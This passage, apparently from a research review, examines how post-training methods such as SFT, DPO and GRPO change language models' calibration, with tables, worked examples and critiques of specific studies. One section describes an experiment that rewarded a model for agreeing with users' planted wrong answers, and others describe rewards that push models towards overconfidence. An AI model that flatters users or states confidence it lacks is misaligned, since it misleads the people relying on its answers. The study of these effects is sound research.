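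The larger post-trained Gemma models have lower ECE mainly because they answer more questions correctly. An overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed 1 minus its accuracy, which it reaches when it is completely certain of every answer, and the 4B, 12B and 27B models all reach about 90% of that maximum. Some developers' post-training harms calibration less. Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B as a check on the other two families. Its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 on the same exam, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 38%.

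Hu and colleagues name their evaluation software and its settings. With those settings, the software normally scores a multiple-choice question by the probability the model assigns to each option. They do not state how they computed confidence, or whether they put the questions to the post-trained models in a chat template, the fixed layout of user and assistant turns that assistants learn in post-training. If they used a template, it could account for some of the overconfidence.

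Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects for six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They used MMLU, an easier exam with four options per question, and first gave the post-trained models exactly the same plain prompt as the base models. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat template raised it further, to 0.22, so the template accounted for only about a sixth of the total increase. The effect of post-training varied greatly between models even with the plain prompt, from 0.057 to 0.080 for the 70B Llama and from 0.062 to 0.384 for the 4B Gemma. (These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, so they are not comparable with the ECE of the chosen answer in the table.)

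The chat format matters more when a model judges an answer it can see. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answers either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, or in the user's turn. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how they measured confidence.

### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

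Researchers who use the probability of an answer letter as confidence can mistake a model's tendency to reply in some other form for doubt about the answer. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate the two by writing the probability of a letter as a product:

P(B) = P(reply starts with a letter) × P(B | reply starts with a letter)

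P(reply starts with a letter) reflects uncertainty about the format, and P(B | reply starts with a letter) reflects uncertainty about the answer.

Suppose a base model starts its reply with a letter 40% of the time, and when it does, it gives B a probability of 0.70. The raw probability of B is then 0.28. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the model looks underconfident by 0.42, although its uncertainty about the answer is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose post-training raises the 40% to 99% and the 0.70 to 0.95, while accuracy stays at 70%. The raw probability of B rises to 0.94 and the raw gap shrinks to 0.24, so calibration seems to improve, even though the gap among replies that start with a letter has grown from 0 to 0.25.

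A study by He and colleagues found this kind of distortion in Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, the base models put little probability on the answer letters and looked underconfident. With five worked examples, they replied with letters and were well calibrated. The assistants built on these models replied with letters even without examples, and were overconfident either way. A fair comparison therefore has to either show the base model the expected format or divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters.

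Measuring a base model's calibration from the probabilities it assigns to answer letters can fail. Müller and colleagues had to drop the base version of Gemma-3-27B from their multiple-choice tests because the answer letters were not among its 20 most probable next tokens. Hu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.04 for the same base model.

He and colleagues also tested whether SFT could teach a format without changing the model's confidence in its answers. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates, replying in the form "(A)", then tested it on MMLU. When only the opening bracket counted towards the loss, the model learned the format, and its calibration stayed close to that of the base model given five examples in its prompt. The model became overconfident on MMLU when the loss included the letter, either alone or with the bracket.

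All the runs used cross-entropy, and none trained the model on MMLU, so the overconfidence there was a side effect. Fine-tuning does not inevitably have this effect, since the run on the bracket also changed the weights, though perhaps by less. He and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the form of the training data. Each example treats one letter as certainly correct, so fitting the examples pushes the model towards certainty about letters. That certainty evidently carried over to other kinds of questions.

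### Agreement among free-text answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* avoids the problem of letters by letting models answer in words. It reports more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Each prompt asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning, and included five examples in that style.

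Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even on mathematics and even with under a billion weights. Phrasing the answer as a full sentence made little difference, which supports the theory that a model can be calibrated about the meaning of its answer, not only its wording. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. This confidence measure does not depend on answer letters, so the loss of calibration in Hu and colleagues' table cannot be purely an artefact of multiple-choice tests.

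### Checkpoints between the base model and the assistant

Comparing a base model with its final version shows only the total effect of post-training, but for a few models, developers have also released intermediate checkpoints. The same experiments included the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it after SFT, and a version after both SFT and DPO. As the theory of proper losses predicts, the SFT model stayed closer to the base model, while the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated.

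In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar series of Mistral models and the Tülu 3 series, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B and continues to RLVR. The models answered 22,267 factual questions in free text, and the confidence in each answer was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The last column below shows what share of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were right, calculated from the paper's counts.

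| Checkpoint | Confident and wrong, of all questions | Confident and right, of all questions | Confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.28% | 6.49% | 96% |
| Llama, SFT | 1.16% | 13.25% | 92% |
| Llama, DPO | 2.79% | 21.29% | 88% |
| Llama, RLVR | 3.83% | 24.62% | 87% |
| Mistral, base | 0.84% | 12.96% | 94% |
| Mistral, SFT | 0.06% | 0.36% | 86% |
| Mistral, DPO | 2.99% | 14.97% | 83% |

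Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors grow almost 14-fold along the Llama line. This figure overstates the loss of calibration, because confident right answers also nearly quadruple. The last column is a better guide. If we treat this confidence as a probability, a calibrated model would be right on at least 95% of its confident answers. The Llama base model meets that standard, and the final model falls about eight points short.

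SFT contributes about as much to this decline as DPO does, and RLVR adds a little more. SFT uses a proper loss, which evidently did not fully prevent the decline, and this counts somewhat against a simple version of the objective explanation. Forgetting could explain the decline during SFT, but so could overfitting to the example answers.

The Mistral SFT model makes only 13 confident errors, mostly because its answers are longer. It answers in sentences of about ten tokens or more, while the base model uses about three tokens. Sentences contain words that could easily have been different, and these lower the average probability. At a lower threshold of 0.80, the SFT model makes 1,473 confident errors and the base model makes 1,341.

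To avoid the problem of length, Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first token, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token. It falls from 3.15 in the Mistral base model to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO, and it also falls at every stage of the Llama line. But an assistant that begins most replies with "The" would have low first-token entropy even if it spread its probability over many different answers, so this measure, too, depends on format as well as confidence. The Llama line is the better evidence because its answers stay at about three tokens throughout.

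Huang and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that changed weights, rather than the chat template, account for most of the overconfidence. In Llama-3-8B, confident errors rose from 18 in the base model to 637 in the assistant with its template, but only to 108 without it, so removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase. The proportion was about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt contained two worked examples that the assistants' plain prompt lacked.

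The template mattered much less in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, possibly because each answer was a letter, which is always a single token. A template can change the wording and length of a free-text answer, and therefore its average token probability.

The exact sizes of the effects Huang and colleagues report are uncertain because their tables give different results. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors grow 35-fold in one table and 10-fold in another. Mistral-7B becomes less accurate after post-training in one table and more accurate in another. Confident errors change in the same direction in all the tables, except for the Mistral SFT model.

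### Exceptions to the pattern

Post-training can only destroy calibration that the base model had, and some base models are poorly calibrated. The base models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, their most common answer to a question was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different answer. For example, if 60% of the samples give the most common answer and that answer is right 98% of the time, the model is underconfident by 38 percentage points.

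This fits the theory's condition that a model must be able to predict its own answer. To test that condition, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on was trained to predict the distribution of its model's final answers from the question alone. Base models were better calibrated in the settings where the add-on succeeded.

Before post-training, models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on both GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems. After post-training, they were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems. No calibration was lost, but confidence on the harder problems rose, which is easier to explain by the post-training objective than by forgetting.

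Stated confidence also became less calibrated after post-training, but the base models had little ability to forget. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six base models to give a percentage for each answer option, and the ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. After post-training, with the chat template, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Cross-entropy calibrates token probabilities, but a model can predict text well without writing percentages that match its accuracy.

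Before post-training, the same models were better calibrated on a related measure, the probability they assign to the word "true" when the prompt asks whether a given answer is correct. On this measure, the two Gemma base models had ECEs of 0.02 and 0.04, and their post-trained versions had ECEs of 0.58 and 0.24 with the plain prompt.

Calibration improved in one comparison. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports that ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.65 in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B to 0.28 in the post-trained version. The base model's token probabilities had almost no relation to whether its answers were right (correlation 0.035). Cataneo does not specify which kind of confidence was used to compute the ECE, or give either model's accuracy. The missing accuracies matter because ECE can fall when accuracy rises and confidence stays the same. A model that is always 90% confident has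 an ECE of 0.65 if it gets 25% of answers right, and 0.28 if it gets 62% right. The result is a clear counterexample to the claim that post-training always raises ECE, but weak evidence that post-training teaches a model to judge its own answers.

Müller and colleagues found that some reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, largely avoided the loss of calibration. They measured the probability of the final answer letter on four multiple-choice tests. Instruction tuning worsened ECE in most families, often by moving nearly all the probability to one letter, though the Mistral models were an exception. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, also concentrated the probability on one letter. The reasoning models from Qwen and DeepSeek largely kept the calibration of their base models or improved on it, and they discussed several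 options in their written reasoning before choosing one.

This does not establish that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the DeepSeek models in the test were distilled versions, which learn through SFT on the output of a larger reasoning model. The reasoning also gives a model information that the base model did not have when it answered. Still, the results varied with the developer rather than with model size, which suggests that overconfidence depends on the details of post-training and is not inevitable. Müller and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to the developers' training recipes.

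### Overconfidence after SFT in other languages

SFT can damage calibration on material far from its training data, as we would expect if the cause were forgetting. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first compared released models before and after post-training, and found that calibration was worse afterward in every language they examined. They then fine-tuned three base models on three public instruction datasets and tested them on translated exams: GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, which is harder and covers 29. The table below covers two of the datasets, OpenHermes and Tülu 3.

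| Model and exam | ECE, base | ECE after SFT (OpenHermes / Tülu 3 data) | ECE after SFT with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 / 0.185 | 0.044 / 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 / 0.066 | 0.043 / 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 / 0.073 | 0.032 / 0.038 |
| Gemma2-2B, MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 / 0.100 | 0.087 / 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.107 |
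| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 / 0.163 | 0.153 / 0.148 |

ECE rose after ordinary SFT in five of the six rows. The exception, Mistral-7B on MMLU-ProX, was already less well calibrated, with a base ECE of 0.150, so it had less room to get worse. Average accuracy rose in every row, but on GlobalMMLU in Yoruba, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, accuracy stayed the same while confidence increased. The training never rewarded confidence in Yoruba, so this increase is a side effect by the narrow definition.

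The last column suggests that the overconfidence comes from the training target. Standard training gives the example answer a target probability of 1. Label smoothing takes away a small part of that, here 10%, and spreads it evenly over all possible outputs. On GlobalMMLU, this brought ECE close to the base model's level, or slightly below it, without additional data in the missing languages and with almost no loss of accuracy. If the overconfidence came from lost information about Yoruba, changing the target on other languages probably would not repair it.

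The more likely cause is that SFT on answers presented as certain teaches models to be more certain in general, as in He and colleagues' runs with answer letters. But the fact that smoothing repairs calibration doesn't prove this on its own, because smoothing lowers confidence whatever made it too high.

### Changes that happen together

Forgetting and a changed training objective could each explain the decline along the Llama line, because each stage takes the model further from the base model, and DPO and RLVR also change the objective.

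The stages differ in their data as well. The Tülu 3 models learned from about 940,000 example answers in SFT, then from preference pairs, and then from problems with checkable answers. Each stage started from the previous stage's weights, so we can't infer from the small additional decline after RLVR what RLVR would have done to the base model directly, or what SFT would have done with the same mathematics problems. The prompts often change too, since base models usually need worked examples and assistants usually get a chat template. Researchers can separate these causes only by starting from one model and varying the objective while keeping the data and prompt the same.

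## Training runs that differ only in the objective

Several experiments come close to this design by training copies of one model on the same questions with different losses. But the copies usually differ in some other way too, such as whether they reason before answering, and most experiments start from a model that has already been post-trained.

### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same questions

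Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps each on data built from the same 35,000 examples. They used SFT for one copy, DPO for another and GRPO for the third. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For tasks with fixed labels, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data included such yes/no judgements, so all three methods trained this second measure directly. The table gives averages over seven tests.

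| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT removed almost four fifths of the expected calibration error (ECE) and improved the ranking. GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE a little, mostly by raising accuracy, and only DPO made the ranking worse, although the paper's abstract describes both as degrading reliability. Because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, the experiment shows that GRPO and DPO fail to repair overconfidence, but not whether they would cause it in a calibrated model.

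The pattern of the errors is more informative than their average size. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, into ten equal groups by confidence. The table lists confidence and then accuracy for the middle groups.

| Group, from least confident | Start | After SFT | After GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.23 / 24% | 0.23 / 15% | 0.00 / 17% | 0.00 / 18% |
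| 4th | 0.98 / 34% | 0.31 / 23% | 0.00 / 30% | 0.00 / 27% |
| 5th | 1.00 / 45% | 0.46 / 44% | 0.01 / 44% | 0.29 / 42% |
| 6th | 1.00 / 59% | 0.64 / 64% | 0.96 / 67% | 1.00 / 62% |
| 7th | 1.00 / 74% | 0.78 / 81% | 1.00 / 79% | 1.00 / 88% |

In the starting model, confidence jumps from near 0 to near 1 where accuracy is only about 30%. After GRPO and DPO it still jumps, but now where accuracy is around 50%. The reward explains why. Suppose that a share a of some indistinguishable answers is right, and the model judges them correct with probability p. The average reward for a correct judgement is

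ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

This is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 1 when a is above one half and at p = 0 when a is below one half. The reward can therefore produce underconfidence as well as overconfidence. The fifth group after GRPO is right 44% of the time, but its confidence is 1%.

DPO gets there by another route. Let Δ be the change in the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" since the start of training. DPO's average loss on these judgements is lowest when

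Δ = log(a ÷ (1 − a)) ÷ β

Xie and colleagues set β to 0.05, which multiplies the evidence by 20. If "Yes" is the right judgement 60% of the time, the log-odds should shift by 8.1, which would move a confidence of 0.5 to 0.9997.

Forgetting could distort these judgements, but it doesn't explain why the jump would move to 50%. SFT, which trained on the same judgements with a proper loss, produced confidence that roughly follows accuracy over the whole range. SFT was also further training on a model that had already changed a great deal, so more training doesn't necessarily worsen calibration. However, all of the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so SFT could correct the model's confidence on exactly this kind of material.

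### Models that reason before they answer

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) also tested models on datasets the models had not been trained on. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on either 500 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 messages to classify as safe or unsafe. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer token, and ran GRPO without a KL penalty. The figures below are averages over the three model sizes.

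| Test set | ECE at the start | ECE after SFT | ECE after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained) | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained) | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| XSTest (not trained) | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

SFT more than halved ECE on every test set, including the two from outside the training data. GRPO reduced ECE less, and most of that reduction came from its larger gain in accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the models' ECE was about 90% of the maximum possible at their accuracy before GRPO and 92% after.

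However, the SFT models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, and two further experiments show how much this could matter. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from the starting models, and at least 94% ended in an answer token with a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer, the model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. After written reasoning, the answer token mostly copies the conclusion, so its probability measures how clearly the text points to an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

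Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that RLVR can't improve calibration because the model produces no calibrated samples to reinforce. Even if the model did produce them, the problem would probably persist, since the standard reward does not depend on how confident a correct answer is. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that RLVR would make even a calibrated model overconfident, but they did not train one to test this.

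Their diagnosis also weakens the comparison in the table. If the answer token's probability is close to 1 after any reasoning, SFT's advantage may come partly from leaving the reasoning out.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (July 2026) compared training objectives for models that all reason. They trained every model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. SFT trained the model to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and GRPO rewarded correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and the larger model supplied target probabilities for each token. The researchers measured confidence as the concentration of the next-token probabilities before, during and after the reasoning. They report how well it ranks problems and solutions, but not ECE.

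| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The AUROC here measures how well a model's confidence before reasoning separates the problems it goes on to solve from those it doesn't. GRPO has the lowest score, 0.320, but this is well below chance (0.5), and reversing the ranking would give 0.680. GRPO's confidence therefore still contains information about difficulty, with the sign flipped. SFT's score of 0.526 is near chance, which is closer to a real loss of information.

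The order changes after the reasoning, when keeping only the most confident solutions helps the GRPO model and hurts the other two trained models. During the reasoning, the SFT model gives the steadiest signal for abandoning poor solutions early. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, abandoning them early to cut the token budget to 30% raised the SFT model's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. The GRPO model's accuracy peaked at 25.1% with half the budget and fell to 22.9% at 30%. The distilled model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones towards the end of the reasoning.

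GRPO's good result after reasoning doesn't contradict Yaldiz and colleagues. They looked only at the answer token, while Li and colleagues averaged over the whole solution, which evidently retains some of the uncertainty.

### Reinforcement learning forgets less

Two studies of forgetting seem to favour reinforcement learning over SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of hyperparameter settings for each method, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, GRPO preserved the old abilities almost completely, even without a KL penalty, while SFT lost much more.

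*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same in Llama and Qwen models. The table gives the accuracy gained on the new task and the average accuracy lost on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, gain / loss | GRPO, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
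| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced the losses from SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task.

Both studies attribute the difference to on-policy data, answers that the model samples from itself during training. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a version of reinforcement learning that ignores wrong answers and trains only on the model's own right ones. This caused as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on fixed right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and saw little change except in Llama models that learned instruction following. They also found that SFT greatly reduced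 forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, but not when it generated them only once, before training.

The studies differ on how closely forgetting tracks the KL divergence from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task and found that it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. In the classifier, weight changes explained at most 58%. They also built training labels that solved the new task with the smallest possible divergence, and SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 in language models, or about 27% of the variation. In one of their small Llama models, SFT on the model's own answers moved the model less than SFT on another model's answers, but reduced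 its accuracy on other tasks more (by 34.6 points against 28.9).

### Why accuracy can survive when calibration does not

If models lost calibration in the same way as they lose old abilities, SFT should damage it more than reinforcement learning does. Xie and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues instead found that SFT left models better calibrated. This is not strong evidence against the forgetting explanation, because no study found both more forgetting and better calibration after SFT in the same runs. The two forgetting studies measured accuracy, not calibration. Xie and colleagues tested models only on the tasks they were trained on, so they could not measure forgetting of other tasks. Yaldiz and colleagues used additional test sets, but these closely resemble the training tasks, and SFT raised accuracy on them, so they showed no forgetting to compare with calibration.

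In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and calibration in the same runs, but without a plain SFT model for comparison. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without a KL penalty. They took the training questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. On six other tests, ordinary reward training left average accuracy almost unchanged (53.3% before, 53.9% after), while the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Calibration got worse without any visible forgetting, but the base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated.

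| Study | Starting model | Confidence | Tests on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Label probability, or "Yes" to a question about the answer | None |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | Answer token | None, only similar tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Concentration of token probabilities | None, only mathematics |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Not measured | Accuracy |
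| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 assistants, 1B to 8B | Not measured | Accuracy |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | Stated confidence | Accuracy and calibration |

A model can keep its accuracy and lose its calibration, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, while calibration also depends on how much probability it gives that answer. In the earlier example of indistinguishable questions, the reward raised confidence from 0.70 to 0.945 without changing the leading answer. The KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, which is the measure Shenfeld and colleagues use, is only 0.30 for this change. In the two small models for which Chen and colleagues report divergences, the values range from 0.4 to 71 for GRPO and from 9 to 1,255 for SFT on another model's answers. If these figures cover whole responses, even the smallest is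 large enough to allow severe overconfidence. However, a large divergence may mostly reflect new wording.

On-policy data may both protect old abilities and cause overconfidence. Suppose the model with 70% confidence samples one answer to each question and trains on the correct ones. It samples the leading answer 70% of the time, and that answer is correct in 70% of those cases, so correct leading answers make up 0.49 of all samples. Correct samples of the other answer make up 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The leading answer's share of the training data is then 0.49 ÷ 0.58, or 84%. Fitting these data exactly raises confidence to 0.84, a second round raises it to 0.93 and a third to 0.97, even though every round uses cross-entropy. The increase comes from the factor p(y), which Sinha and colleagues proposed to cancel. Chen and colleagues' repeated SFT on fresh samples should therefore protect old abilities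 but still produce overconfidence, although they did not measure calibration.

The effect disappears if each question contributes exactly one right answer, because the leading answer then makes up 70% of the data. Xie and colleagues built their TriviaQA training set in roughly this way, sampling until the model produced a right answer.

Damani and colleagues found the opposite combination in one of their models. They first gave it a short round of SFT on 500 mathematics problems with written analyses of uncertainty, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration. Its accuracy on unrelated tests dropped significantly, which they suspect was catastrophic forgetting, but it was the best calibrated of all their models on those tests.

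### Rewards that include calibration

Leng, Huang and colleagues proposed an early correction to the RLHF reward in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They found that reward models tended to score answers higher when they stated high confidence, regardless of quality, and adjusted the rewards to counter this.

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from the usual reward. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. A model that chose an answer certain to be wrong and stated zero confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its reward would be zero.

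Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, receives an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, receives 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded score avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

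In the HotpotQA runs, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the ordinary reward, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On the six other tests, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary reward, and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.50. The results still depend on how confidence is measured. On HotpotQA, the ordinarily trained model's stated confidence ranked its answers no better than chance, but the token probabilities of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72.

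In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward reduces accuracy. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its confident answers tend to be right, the update that improves calibration partly opposes the one that improves accuracy. The model can lower its average confidence by giving confident answers less often, but those are the answers that tend to be right. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible result, not how training reaches it.

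Their own method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the tokens in which the model states its confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over five exams.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| Start | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
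| GRPO | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR is 3.9 points less accurate than GRPO when GRPO doesn't have to state a confidence, but only 0.9 points less accurate when it does. Most of the apparent loss in accuracy therefore comes from requiring a stated confidence. DCPO avoids even that loss. Without the separation, its accuracy falls to 57.3% and its ECE rises to 0.258.

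Ma and colleagues also report that GRPO makes overconfidence worse, based on a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 in a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their formula, this quantity can't be larger than ordinary ECE, yet it is larger here, so the calculation must differ from the formula. Ordinary ECE fell. Average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but accuracy rose more, from 27.5% to 42.5%.

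DCPO's calibration reward is not quite proper either. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the answer's own correctness with the share of right answers in its group. If the two are weighted equally and the model gets a question right 70% of the time, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones then minimises the average distance by stating 0.85 rather than 0.7.

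Yaldiz and colleagues added a cross-entropy loss on the answer token itself, which pulls the token's probability towards 1 when the answer is right and towards 1/K, an even spread over the K options, when it is wrong. With accuracy a, the confidence that minimizes this loss is a + (1 − a)/K, which is higher than a, so this method too leaves some overconfidence. Averaged over the three models, it reduced ECE from 0.19 to 0.13 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.15 to 0.10 on XSTest, compared with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy changed by less than two points.

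These results favour the objective explanation, which predicted that a better reward would improve calibration without an anchor. They also show that a model can move away from the base model without becoming overconfident. But RLCR and DCPO train models to state their confidence, which base models do badly, so the models may have learned a new skill instead of keeping an old one. Yaldiz and colleagues worked with token probabilities, but their starting models were already overconfident. A harder test of the forgetting explanation would be to take a base model with well-calibrated token probabilities, train it with a proper reward and no anchor, and then measure those probabilities on unrelated questions.

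### A reward for agreeing with wrong answers

A calibration term can help only if the reward correctly identifies right answers. If the reward is higher when the model agrees with a user's mistakes, a Brier term based on the same judgement would teach the model to be confident in those mistakes.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested a reward of this kind, without a calibration term. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. Sahoo also trained a control model by SFT on correct answers to 3,000 TriviaQA questions, then measured the probabilities of the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions.

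| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| SFT on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| GRPO for agreement | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. Calibration error rose by 0.006 over the starting model, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). This is the only one of these experiments that measured both accuracy and calibration on an unrelated test after SFT and after reinforcement learning, but the differences are too small to distinguish between the explanations.

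The training may have been too weak. It lasted 750 steps with a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), and before training the model had already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. The reward would most directly raise confidence when a user suggests a wrong answer, and the MMLU questions included no such suggestions. Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret, because a second reward gave the model up to 0.5 points for using words that express certainty.

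## Tests of what survives post-training and what can be recovered

The training experiments show which objectives raise a model's confidence, but not what happens to the information behind that confidence. A base model that is 90% sure of one answer and 60% sure of another has some internal estimate of the difference. Post-training might erase that estimate, or it might only change how the model expresses it.

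### Stretched and collapsed confidence

Suppose a base model answers two equal-sized groups of two-choice questions. It gets 90% of the first group right and 60% of the second, and its confidence matches its accuracy on each. Post-training then raises its confidence without changing its answers. It might sharpen the confidence to 0.996 on the first group and 0.73 on the second, or raise both to 0.99.

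| Model | Confidence on the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| Sharpened | 0.996 / 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.179 |
| Sharpened, then rescaled | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
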